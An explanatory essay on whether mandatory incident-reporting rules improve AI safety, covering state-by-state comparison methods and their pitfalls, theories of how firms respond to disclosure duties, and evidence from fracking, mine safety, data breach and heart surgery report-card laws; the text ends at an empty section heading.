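# Do reporting rules make AI safer? Evidence from differences between states and countries

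## What a comparison between jurisdictions can test

A reporting rule is a legal duty to give information about a system or an incident to a regulator, the public or both. Hospitals and carmakers have had such duties for decades, and some governments now impose them on companies that build or use artificial intelligence. One US state may require a report of every driverless car crash on its roads while the state next door requires none, and the same company may run the same cars in both. Researchers can compare such places before and after a rule takes effect. If reporting makes companies act more safely, or leads them to test elsewhere, then safety or the amount of testing should change differently in places with the rule than in places without it.

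The rules differ in three main areas. For automated vehicles (AVs), whose software does all the driving with or without a safety driver on board, states vary in what companies must disclose about crashes, mileage and software failures. For automated decision tools, which score or rank people for jobs, loans or public benefits, some governments require a published bias test or an entry in a public register, but many require neither. For frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, a few US states have begun requiring developers to report serious safety incidents.

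### Reporting and the duties around it

A reporting rule by itself requires a company to provide information but leaves it free to act as before. Other rules are stricter. A permit system lets the regulator keep a company off the road until the company satisfies it. An audit requires an outside check, a penalty punishes bad conduct, and a ban prohibits the activity.

Legislators seldom enact a reporting rule alone. Since 2012, California has required manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to get a special permit before testing on public roads and to carry liability insurance, according to *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of state laws on these vehicles. In Britain, Policy@Manchester's *A future for autonomous vehicles in the UK* (2024) recommends that firms submit data on unplanned stops and "vehicle retrieval events" so that a regulator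 can decide whether to grant or refuse further permissions. A firm with bad figures could then lose its right to operate.

If a state starts requiring permits, insurance and crash reports on the same day, and crashes then fall, comparing it with another state can show only the combined effect of the three requirements. To isolate the effect of reporting, researchers would need a state that adopted only the crash report requirement.

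### Subtracting one change from another

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign who receives a treatment. AI laws won't be assigned to states at random, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which a rule applies to some people or firms but not to similar others, and compare the two groups. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular account of the work that won that year's economics prize, lists policy changes in some regions of a country as a common source of natural experiments.

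The best-known comparison of this kind is about the minimum wage. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its hourly minimum from $4.25 to $5.05, and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania. Employment changes for many reasons, so they could have learned little from New Jersey alone. Eastern Pennsylvania had a similar labor market and no raise, so they could use it to judge roughly how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the raise. Contrary to the conventional wisdom, they found that the raise had no effect on the number of employees.

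Such a comparison uses difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in places without a rule from the change in places that adopted one. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) dates the method to the 1840s and describes it as now the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a state adopts a reporting rule for AVs, and that injury crashes there fall from 4.0 to 3.0 per million miles. In a second state, which has no such rule, they fall from 4.2 to 3.6. The second state's fall of 0.6 stands for everything that would have happened anyway, such as better software. Without the rule, then, the adopting state would have gone from 4.0 to 3.4. It went to 3.0. The estimated effect of the rule is

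(3.0 − 4.0) − (3.6 − 4.2) = −0.4,

or 0.4 fewer injury crashes per million miles.

An effect of that size is hard to detect because injury crashes are rare and their number varies by chance. If crashes occur independently, the cars would have to drive roughly 370 million miles in each state before the rule, and the same number after it, for a difference of 0.4 to be two standard errors from zero. A test fleet driving one million miles a year could have about four injury crashes one year and three the next even if no law changed.

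Researchers must also decide whether to average over places or people. Baker and colleagues show why this matters by asking whether expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, changed the death rate among adults aged 20 to 64. A 2012 Supreme Court ruling left the expansion to each state, so some states expanded in 2014, others later and some never. With every county counted equally, deaths per 100,000 rose by 9.3 in the states that expanded in 2014 and by 9.1 in those that had not expanded by 2019, a difference of 0.1 after rounding. With every adult counted equally, the same comparison gives a fall of 2.6. Both results are correct, the first for the average county and the second for the average adult. Much of the gap between such results comes from large places. California made up 4.5% of the states that expanded in 2014 but had 27.7% of their adults.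 AV testing is even more concentrated, so a study that weighted every mile equally would largely be a study of a few cities.

### What has to be true

The estimate of 0.4 is right only if, without the rule, the adopting state's rate would have fallen by 0.6, as its neighbor's did. This assumption is called parallel trends. Baker and colleagues call it "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe what would have happened in the adopting state without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the two states' rates moved together in earlier years. That helps, though Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence.

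The assumption also depends on the scale. If the comparison state had started at 8.4 crashes per million miles and fallen to 7.2, subtraction would give −1.0 + 1.2, and the rule would appear to have added 0.2 crashes per million miles. In percentages, the rule would appear to have reduced crashes, since they fell by a quarter where it applied and by a seventh in the comparison state. A researcher needs a reason beyond these four numbers to choose one scale over the other. The choice matters less when the comparison state has a similar starting rate.

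The comparison also requires that there be no spillover, meaning that a rule in one place must not change what firms do in another. This is hard to satisfy with driverless cars. A company that finds a fault because it had to write a crash report will probably send the corrected software to its whole fleet. The rule then causes part of the comparison state's improvement, so 0.4 is too small. If the company instead moves its riskiest testing to the comparison state, crashes there go up and 0.4 is too large.

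Spillover causes a different problem when the question is where companies test, because the movement itself is under study. If ten test cars leave the adopting state for the comparison state, one state loses ten and the other gains ten, so the method gives a difference of twenty. But only ten cars moved, and the national total is unchanged.

For the comparison to work, nothing else relevant can change in only one state at the same time. A new permit requirement or an icy winter on one side of the border would break this condition. Timing matters too. If companies clean up their operations when the legislature passes the rule, months before it takes effect, the "before" figure already includes some of the benefit. In such cases, Baker and colleagues treat the announcement as the start date.

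Finally, the state must not have adopted the rule because of a temporary change in the outcome. Legislators tend to act after something has gone wrong. If 4.0 was the rate in an unusually bad year, it would probably have dropped the next year without the law, and the method would count that drop as an effect of the law. This problem doesn't arise when a state adopts a rule because its crash rate has always been high, provided the gap between the states would have stayed the same, because subtraction removes a constant gap.

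Comparing states may not isolate the effect of autonomous vehicle (AV) laws. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* describes state governments and private industry shaping these laws together, and names California, Nevada and Texas as frontrunners in testing. Mallinson and colleagues add that states compete for technology firms, which gives the firms leverage over the terms. The states with the most developed rules may therefore also have the most AVs, the most eager companies and the fastest-changing software. Crash rates in those states would probably follow a different trend from those elsewhere even if the rules had no effect.

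Comparisons are also limited because few places have adopted any reporting rule. The standard ways of calculating uncertainty assume many places with the rule and many without, and Roth and colleagues note that they can perform poorly when only a handful have it. When states adopt at different dates, the regression that researchers long relied on can even get the sign of the effect wrong. With one state that adopted the rule and one neighbor that didn't, the method still produces an estimate, but the data can't separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that happened in the adopting state that year.

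### When the rule changes the count

Those conditions apply to a study of any law. Reporting rules pose a further difficulty because they change how the outcome is measured.

Call the share of real events that end up in the reports the capture rate. Before the rule, perhaps half of all injury crashes reach the regulator's files, through police, complaints and voluntary disclosure. The rule obliges companies to report and the share climbs to 80%. In the state without a rule it stays at half. The invented figures then look like this:

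| Injury crashes per million miles | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting state, true rate | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Comparison state, true rate | 4.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Adopting state, recorded (50%, then 80%) | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Comparison state, recorded (50% throughout) | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The rule prevented 0.4 crashes per million miles, but a researcher with only the records would conclude that it caused 0.7. Even if the capture rate had risen less, from 50% to 67%, the recorded crash rate in the adopting state would have stayed at 2.0, hiding a one-quarter fall in the actual rate.

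The error can also go the other way. If the true crash rate stays at 4.0 but companies learn to define crashes narrowly, and the share of crashes recorded falls from 50% to 35%, the recorded rate falls from 2.0 to 1.4. That looks like a 30% gain in safety.

Hospitals, which must report infections in many countries, have met both problems. *Beyond the operating room*, a systematic review of infections after bowel surgery, warns that better record-keeping and more active searching after patients go home can artificially raise the infection rate. It cites a study where hospitals with better audits had higher rates. It also says this effect tends to fade, and two of the studies it covers found that the benefits of surveillance were clearest after the fifth year. A comparison made in the first year or two of a reporting rule therefore uses the count when it is least reliable.

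Pressure to look good, however, can lead to underreporting. *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, a survey of American hospitals about bloodstream infections from catheters, describes this pressure as immense when the law makes hospitals' figures public. The publicity may matter a great deal. In *The step from a voluntary to a mandatory national nosocomial infection surveillance*, a study of neonatal intensive care units, the units required to take part recorded infections about as accurately as earlier volunteers had, and reduced them by as much. But their figures were confidential, and only the head of each department saw them. Companies whose crash reports are made public may not report as accurately.

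Missing data is often a more basic problem than a shifting capture rate. Difference-in-differences needs average outcomes for the adopting and comparison states, both before and after adoption. A new reporting rule supplies only the adopting state's average after adoption. The other three averages may not exist, because nobody was required to keep count.

Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring the outcome through a source other than the reporting firm. For road safety, that could mean police crash records, insurance claims or hospital admissions. They can also focus on events so serious that nearly all of them come to light under any law, such as deaths, though there are far fewer of these to count. Crash rates also depend on accurate mileage, which needs an outside source as well, because a company that must report its crashes may not have to report how far its cars drove.

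Outside figures need checking too. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) simulates a policy that changes traffic to one website but not to another. The comparison is valid by construction, and the true effect is the same in every version. Only the way a measuring platform turns real visits into published estimates varies, and that alone can distort the result. The distortion comes from measurement error that changes along with the policy. If police start filling in a special form for AV crashes in the month that the reporting rule begins, police records have the same defect as company reports.

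One partial check is to look at an outcome that the measure should not affect. The catheter survey tested whether hospitals that reported following the catheter guidelines also reported less pneumonia from ventilators, which the guidelines do not target. If they did, the more likely explanation would be that hospitals were reporting better results than they had. Similarly, if recorded car crashes of every kind fell after a rule about one kind, that would be a reason to doubt the records.

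Outside measurement is much more limited in the other two areas. Insurers hear about dented cars no matter who was driving, but hardly anyone outside an AI developer is in a position to notice a safety incident on its internal systems.

### States as laboratories

The idea of learning from differences between states is much older than AI. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state refuse a license to a new ice company where the existing supply was adequate. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting at a time when the Depression had thrown economic policy into doubt, wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", trying new measures "without risk to the rest of the country".

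Brandeis was arguing that courts should let states experiment, and his dissent did not discuss how to interpret the results. Still, his phrase about risk comes close to the no-spillover assumption. That assumption suits ice, which a local plant makes for local customers, but it suits software rather badly, because a developer in one state can serve users in all fifty, and a change made to satisfy one legislature may reach users in every state.

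Mallinson and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Business and Politics*. They noted that most research on AI governance deals with national governments, while gridlock in the US Congress has left much of the work to the states. They studied autonomous vehicle law because states had been legislating on it for more than a decade. Using a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures, they sorted the laws passed between 2010 and 2023 into six components: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operator requirements, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data.

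Forty states had at least one of the six components, ten had none, and only California had all six. Eighteen states had authorized testing on public roads, and five had addressed the privacy of the data that vehicles collect.

The count has two weaknesses for studying reporting. First, reporting is not one of its six components. Louisiana, for instance, requires reports after an accident, but the duty appears among its operator requirements, along with rules on remote drivers. Second, the count records whether a state has legislated on a subject, but not what the law does. California applies its restrictions on using wireless devices at the wheel to operators of AVs, while Florida exempts them from its own, and both states get the same mark. A researcher who used these marks to sort states into strict and lax would group states with opposite rules together.

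Mallinson and colleagues asked other researchers to use the variety among the states to learn how different policy designs affect businesses and consumers. They did not try to estimate the effect of any law. They suggested studying how TikTok bans affect social media activity, how licensing and liability rules affect AV adoption, and how algorithmic transparency affects public trust in AI. They also called for more data on the laws, covering other AI technologies as well as vehicles.

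The transparency example comes closest to reporting, but its outcome is trust. People may trust a company more because it publishes its crashes, even if it has just as many as before. To extend the agenda to safety, researchers would have to go back through the statutes to record who must report what, to whom and from which date, and then find crash and mileage figures for states that never required companies to report them.

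## What theory predicts about reporting and location

Even with those crash and mileage figures, a researcher would need to know what patterns to look for. A report can improve safety only if someone acts on it or the firm learns something by writing it. Customers and investors, regulators, competitors, and the firm's own managers might each turn a report into safer conduct, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

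### Who might act on a report

Customers and investors can respond to safety reports only if they can see them. If a robotaxi company's published crash record is bad, some passengers will choose another service and some investors will put their money elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to fix its cars. If this pressure matters, safety should improve more where the state publishes reports than where it keeps them confidential, and more at firms that carry paying passengers than at firms that are only testing. Ridership or share prices should also fall when bad figures come out.

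Regulators can also act on confidential reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which developers report risks and incidents to government. If a developer reported that its model had gained new hacking abilities, for example, national security officials could propose more tests. The paper warns that agencies may lack the capacity to analyze the reports or respond to them. If reporting works because regulators act on it, safety should improve after actions such as a recall or a suspended permit, and should improve most for the faults regulators pursued. It should improve little where nobody reads the reports. Any such improvement would be an effect of reporting and enforcement together.

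Competitors can learn from one another's failures. If one company reports that its cars misread the lights on school buses, others can check theirs. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some, to discourage free-riding. If firms do learn this way, one kind of failure should become less common at firms that had never reported it, soon after another firm did. This learning is another form of spillover because companies in the comparison state can read the same published report, so a comparison between states could miss the benefit completely.

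Firms may draw other lessons from a rival's report. Kao and Cunningham (2026) found in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* that when the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports about medical devices, innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to news about competitors' products. That figure alone doesn't show whether firms gave up dangerous designs or good ones.

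Publishing a safety warning might also lead a rival to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models two AI laboratories, one of which finds evidence that its system is dangerous and can publish a warning. The warning helps defenders patch the weakness. But dangerous abilities are more common in advanced systems, so the rival also infers that the first laboratory may be ahead, and may rush to catch up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore stay silent more often.

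In Ding's numerical illustration, the chance of an accident is 3.6% if nobody can issue warnings. With a moderate reward for reporting, 4.2% of projects lead to a public warning, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the risk falls by 0.02 percentage points. With a larger reward, 7.7% of projects lead to a warning, but the rival speeds up every time, and the risk is 0.08 percentage points higher than with no warnings. Counting reports would therefore make the larger reward look successful even though it increases the risk.

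In Ding's model, laboratories choose whether to warn. With the same numbers, if a law forced them to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would always speed up and the risk would rise to 3.8%. If the law instead sent every finding to the defenders in confidence, and they could protect people just as well, the risk would fall to 3.0%. Public reporting, which customers need, could therefore do harm when a report also reveals technical progress. This is a bigger worry for frontier AI than for driverless cars, because a crash report does little to advertise a company's technical progress.

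The firm's managers may change course simply because they have to count incidents. Someone who must count every collision may notice that half happen during left turns. In that case, improvement should begin when the counting begins, before outsiders have read anything, and it should appear under confidential reporting too. The neonatal units whose infection figures went only to the head of each department fit this pattern. The improvement should also be largest for the events the firm counts. If events outside the reporting duty become more common at the same time, managers have probably moved effort away from them.

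### How the duty could fail

A firm that must disclose what it learns about its product's risks may choose to learn less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that doesn't know how dangerous its product is but can pay for a test. In an example with invented profits, the firm earns 100 if customers know the product is safe, 20 if they know it is dangerous, and 50 if they know nobody has tested it. The test is equally likely to find the product safe or dangerous.

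If the law requires publication, a firm that tests earns 60 on average, 10 more than one that doesn't. If publication is voluntary, the firm publishes a good result and hides a bad one. Customers become suspicious of silence, so suppose a silent firm earns only 40. A firm that tests then earns 70 on average, 30 more than one that doesn't. A firm whose test would cost 20 therefore tests if publication is voluntary but not if it is required.

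Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes better use of what firms know, but firms learn less under it. This result depends on customers bearing the harm. Under strict liability, where the firm compensates every victim however careful it was, customers don't need the information and the two rules have the same effect. The duty would also do no damage if the government could dictate which tests to run, but regulators seldom know enough to do that well. For instance, US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. In the basic model, the firm can learn about the danger but can't reduce it, so the model can't show whether disclosure leads to safer products.

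A reporting rule may discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to report. This effect should be smaller for crashes, which happen whether or not the company looks for them, than for tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities, which yield nothing to report if the developer never runs them. Kolt and colleagues raise the same concern about AI developers. If the effect occurs, companies would run fewer tests or log less after the rule began, while the number of events that outsiders can detect would not fall. Minor incidents would disappear from the reports faster than serious ones, which are harder to miss.

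A firm can also keep full records but define the reportable event narrowly. For example, a disengagement occurs when a driver or the software switches off self-driving because of a failure or for safety. If a safety driver takes over out of caution, one company may count it and another may not. Narrow definitions would produce large gaps in reported events between companies with similar cars, or a sudden drop in reports when a company revises its internal guidance. If the law requires reports only above some amount of damage, a cluster of damage estimates just below that amount would be suspicious.

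A company that avoided hard test conditions would lower its reported rate without misreporting anything. Suppose a car needs help once per 1,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and five times per 1,000 miles on city streets at night. A company that divides its driving equally between the two reports a rate of 3.0. If it moves to 90% suburban driving, it reports 1.4, though the car is no better on either kind of road. To detect this, a researcher needs mileage broken down by road, time and weather, because the rate within each condition would stay flat while the mix changed. The harm might come later, when the company put into service a car that had been tested little on difficult streets.

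Finally, a firm may treat reporting as its whole duty, filing complete forms on time without changing the car. The capture rate could then be very high, but the same faults would recur, software corrections would be no more frequent than before, and crashes in police or insurance records would follow the same trend as in the comparison state.

A rise in recorded incidents is not by itself evidence of any of these failures. *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Wagner, Akyildirim and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside monitors identified more misleading company statements after governments in 53 countries required companies to disclose environmental and social information. The rise was concentrated among larger, more visible firms and where scrutiny was stronger, which suggests it came more from better detection than from worse conduct.

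### Race to the bottom or California effect

Reporting rules could also change where companies operate. The usual fear is a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies. The standard American example is corporate law. A company can register in any state and do business in all of them, so states competed for registrations by offering the rules that managers liked best, and Delaware attracted the most.

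The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, the California effect, in the 1990s. Companies that want to sell in a large market with strict rules must meet its standards, and once they do, they often find it cheaper to make all their products that way. They may then ask their own governments to adopt the strict rules, which would burden competitors that haven't adapted.

Market size helps determine which of the two patterns occurs. A company will accept a strict rule if leaving the market would cost more than complying. In *Exporting Standards*, a study of how European Union rules spread through markets, Bradford (2014) points out that an EU directive on recycling cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars there, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many, adapted.

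It also matters whether the regulated activity can move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow their government's rules. Capital can leave much more easily. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan (2002) therefore expect the California effect mainly for rules about products, and less for rules about how firms make them. A buyer can't tell steel made in a clean furnace from steel made in a dirty one, so one country's rule requiring clean furnaces gives a foreign steelmaker no reason to change its own.

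The third condition is whether the company can sell different versions of its product in different places. Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with EU chemicals law because separate versions would have cost too much, but film distributors sold DVDs with different codes for different regions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers similar conditions for the EU's AI rules, including a company's ability to leave the market and the cost of making different versions.

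By these criteria, driverless car testing looks fairly easy to move. Testing is part of developing the product, and software tested in Arizona can later run in California. A commercial robotaxi service can't move in the same way, because its passengers live in a particular city. A reporting duty on testing is therefore more likely to drive activity away than the same duty on carrying passengers.

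Reporting is partly divisible by state, because a company will probably build one crash-recording system for its whole fleet but can send reports only to the states that require them. A California effect in reporting might therefore change what companies record in every state without adding any public reports in the states that have no rule.

Evidence from older industries is mostly against a race to the bottom. The studies that Vogel and Kagan review found that environmental rules had little influence on where firms located, partly because compliance cost most firms fairly little. Firms can move freely only when several conditions are met, including low moving costs and little investment tied to the old site. Companies testing self-driving vehicles can move the vehicles by truck, but they have also invested in mapping local streets and training local staff. Vogel and Kagan add that governments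 may hold back from stricter rules because they fear losing business, even when the fear is mistaken. A threat to leave could therefore weaken a reporting rule even if no company moved.

### When a company leaves

Suppose that state A's roads, weather and engineers make it worth 2.0 million dollars a year more to a testing company than state B, which has no special rules. In A, reporting costs the company 0.2 million a year, permit delays cost 1.6 million, and expected penalties (the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size) come to 0.5 million.

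| Rules in state A | Cost per year, $ million | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, permits and penalties | 2.3 | Leaves |
| Permits and penalties only | 2.1 | Leaves |
| Reporting and permits only | 1.8 | Stays |
| Reporting and penalties only | 0.7 | Stays |

The company leaves because 2.3 exceeds 2.0. It would leave even without the reporting duty, because 2.1 exceeds 2.0. Removing either the permit delays or the penalties would be enough to make it stay. But if it left soon after filing an embarrassing crash report, the press would probably blame the reporting duty.

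The reporting duty changes where a company locates only if A is worth between 2.1 and 2.3 million more to it than B. If this difference in value were spread evenly from zero to 4 million across 200 companies, A's rules together would drive away about 115, and dropping the reporting duty would bring back about 10.

This arithmetic assumes that penalties don't depend on reports, which may be wrong. Suppose that without reports the regulator would discover fewer violations and expected penalties would fall to 0.2 million. Dropping the duty would then cut the total to 1.8 million, and the company would stay. In that case the press would be right, even though the paperwork costs only 0.2 million. A company may object to reporting mainly because of what the regulator will do with the reports.

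### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule may also cover only some of the firms that contribute to a product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that such a rule can make the product less safe than no rule would. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and invests in its safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and can add more safety. The two share the revenue, which rises in proportion to the final level of safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the one before.

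With costs and revenue set to 1 and revenue split equally, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety without regulation, for a total of 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to bring safety to at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing because the specialist must make up the difference. Safety then falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

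That loss of safety is small, but a weaker floor can cause a larger one. With the same numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that floor, a loss of up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer does better by ignoring the rule and investing as before. At 0.50 or above, the rule can't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, under their cost assumptions, some weak floor will reduce safety however the firms divide the revenue, provided that neither takes all of it.

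Floors on both firms can avoid the problem. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1.0 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Each firm gains from the other's investment, but without a rule neither can trust the other to make it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also finds that the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work, while competition pushes the firms downstream to invest more.

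Laufer and colleagues model safety standards, not reporting. A reporting duty sets no minimum level of safety, so it doesn't oblige a specialist to repair what the developer neglected. It could have a similar effect only if the reports had consequences. For example, customers might abandon specialists with bad records, and the developer might then rely on the specialists to fix its faults.

A comparison between states could then give badly misleading results. Take the same costs and revenue, but with a specialist in each of two states, both using the same developer's system. Without a rule, the developer invests 0.50, each specialist adds 0.25, and both products reach 0.75. State A then sets a floor of 0.74 for its specialist. The developer's most profitable response is to cut its investment to 0.25. A's specialist makes up the difference and reaches 0.74, while B's adds its usual 0.25 and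 reaches only 0.50. Safety has fallen in both states, but difference-in-differences gives

(0.74 − 0.75) − (0.50 − 0.75) = +0.24,

an apparent gain from the rule.

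## Disclosure laws in other industries

Older disclosure laws have had mixed results. Harm fell by about a tenth after US states required gas drillers to publish details of their wells, and after Congress required some mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. However, public report cards on heart surgery led surgeons to avoid very sick patients, and re-examination did not support a well-known finding that restaurant grades cut food poisoning by 20%.

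### Fracking and river water

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces water, sand and chemicals into deep rock to release oil and gas. Between 2010 and 2015, one US state after another began requiring operators to file a form for each newly fracked well, giving its exact location, the operator's name and the chemicals in the fluid. Most of the forms went to a public website. The rules set no limit on pollution, so they are close to a pure reporting requirement.

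Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested whether rivers became cleaner after the rules took effect, using water measurements instead of operators' reports. Fracked wells bring up very salty wastewater, and when it leaks, the levels of bromide, chloride, barium and strontium rise in nearby streams. Monitoring stations had measured these four substances for years before any state required disclosure, which provided a baseline. Researchers who studied an earlier US disclosure law, the Toxics Release Inventory, had no figures for factories' emissions before reporting began, and they still dispute what that law achieved.

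All 16 states in the sample adopted a rule, leaving none to use as a comparison, so Bonetti and colleagues compared watersheds within each state. A watershed is an area that drains to a common outlet, and those in the study average about 230 square miles. The 325,351 water readings, taken from 2006 to 2019, cover 2,209 watersheds. Companies had fracked wells in some of them before the rule, while nobody fracked in others nearby at any time. A dry summer or heavy road salting in winter affects both groups, so subtracting the change in one group from the change in the other should remove its effect.

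After disclosure began, levels of the four substances fell by 14% in the fracking watersheds relative to others in the same state, and by 9% relative to closer neighbors in the same river basin. The second figure is probably too small, because some of those neighbors lie downstream of fracked wells and their water would have improved too. When Bonetti and colleagues kept only neighbors at higher elevations, the drop was about 17%. In the statewide comparison, the drops in chloride, barium and strontium were each statistically significant, but the change in bromide was not.

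Pollution from a new well peaks between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when most of the wastewater comes up. That peak was 22% smaller after disclosure began. Spills and other incidents fell by 5 to 6% in four states with records up to 2015. Operators also drilled slightly fewer wells, but Bonetti and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the improvement to cleaner operation of the wells that were drilled.

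The forms list the chemicals that operators pump into wells, but the salts in the rivers come from wastewater, which the forms don't describe. Operators therefore improved something they did not have to report. They also reported using fewer hazardous chemicals, but the water improved no more where the chemical mix had changed most. Outside pressure explains these results better than the idea that managers worked on whatever they had to count. After the rules took effect, local newspapers ran more articles about fracking and water, anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers, and protests became more common.

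The water also improved more where that pressure was likely to be strong. The fall was 17% in counties with a local newspaper and 9% in those without, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. It was 13% where listed companies owned many of the wells and 6% where they owned few. The fall was also larger in states that made operators file quickly, at 14% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 24%). In the slower states it was 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

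The main threat to these results is that other rules took effect at the same time. Pennsylvania's disclosure rule took effect on April 16, 2012, along with new standards for well construction, and Wyoming's took effect on August 17, 2010, along with rules on well casing and blowouts. Bonetti and colleagues adjusted for the number of wastewater and drilling rules in each state and got nearly the same estimates. But a count gives every rule the same weight, so a strong drilling standard could still account for some of the fall in salts. A more persuasive check is that salts did not fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the disclosure rules did not cover.

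The uncertainty may also be somewhat larger than the main estimates imply, because Bonetti and colleagues treat each watershed as a separate experiment, though each legislature decided for all the watersheds in its state at once. They report that other ways of grouping the data lead to the same conclusions.

### Mine safety and stolen identities

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public, so the law changed only how likely investors were to see them. This makes it an unusually clean test of how publicity affects safety.

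A 2016 working paper by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, published in a journal the next year, compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners did not. Injuries and citations for safety violations each fell by about 11% at the mines whose owners had to disclose, relative to the others. The law professor Karen Woody summarized the working paper in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, giving the declines as 11% for citations per inspection hour and 13% for injuries, across 151 registered owners.

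Mines report their own injuries, so a fall in injuries could mean that managers were recording fewer of them. But federal inspectors issue the citations, and those fell by a similar amount. Labor productivity also fell, which is consistent with miners working more carefully. Christensen and colleagues also found that share prices moved when companies disclosed citations, so at least some investors were paying attention to the disclosures.

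Some of the 11% effect may be due to a mine explosion rather than the disclosure rule. Congress passed the law a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A company listed on the stock market owned the mine, so investors and inspectors might have watched listed mine owners more closely after the disaster even without the rule.

Data breach laws, which require companies to tell people when somebody may have stolen their personal information, have had smaller and less certain effects. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the states' different adoption dates to compare identity theft in states with and without a law, based on victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. An early version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, found an average reduction of 2%, as the security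 expert Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The published version, with two more years of data, estimated a 6.1% reduction in identity theft caused by breaches.

A small effect is unsurprising, because corporate breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts. A law that prevented one in ten of those would reduce all identity theft by no more than 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from other changes. Two further problems probably push the estimate toward zero. People who have just received a warning letter are more likely to notice and report a fraudulent loan, so the law may raise the share of thefts that get reported. And a company that tightens its security because of one state's law will usually protect customers in other states too.

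*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of data breach notification laws as still "far from settled". More data may not settle it, because by about 2022 every state had a law, which left researchers no state to use as a current comparison. The laws also differ, so an average across them could hide a few that work. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a newer study that sorts the laws by whether companies must also notify regulators, by who can enforce the duty, and by how likely harm must be before companies must tell anyone.

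### Heart surgery report cards

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates of individual hospitals and surgeons for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. Patients could use these rates to choose better hospitals and surgeons, but a surgeon can lower a published death rate without operating any better by declining patients who are likely to die.

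In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 100 patients who need an operation. Of these, 80 are in fair condition and have a 2% chance of dying after surgery, and 20 are severely ill and have a 10% chance. If the hospital operates on everyone, it can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If surgeons instead turn away 15 of the severely ill, those patients receive a less effective treatment and have a 14% chance of dying. The hospital then expects 2.1 deaths in 85 operations, so its published rate falls to 2.5%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 4.2.

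Official report cards adjust for how sick patients are. This reduces the reward for turning people away but doesn't remove it, because surgeons can see risks that the adjustment formula leaves out.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this using national data on Medicare patients at risk for heart surgery, whether or not a surgeon operated on them. Because the data included patients who were turned away, a hospital could not improve the measured results by refusing someone. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. Patients and hospitals were better matched after the report cards, as intended. But according to a summary by the University of Bristol, hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Dranove and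 colleagues found higher spending on care and worse health, especially among sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

A researcher who had looked only at published death rates could have reached the opposite conclusion.

### How much harm goes unreported

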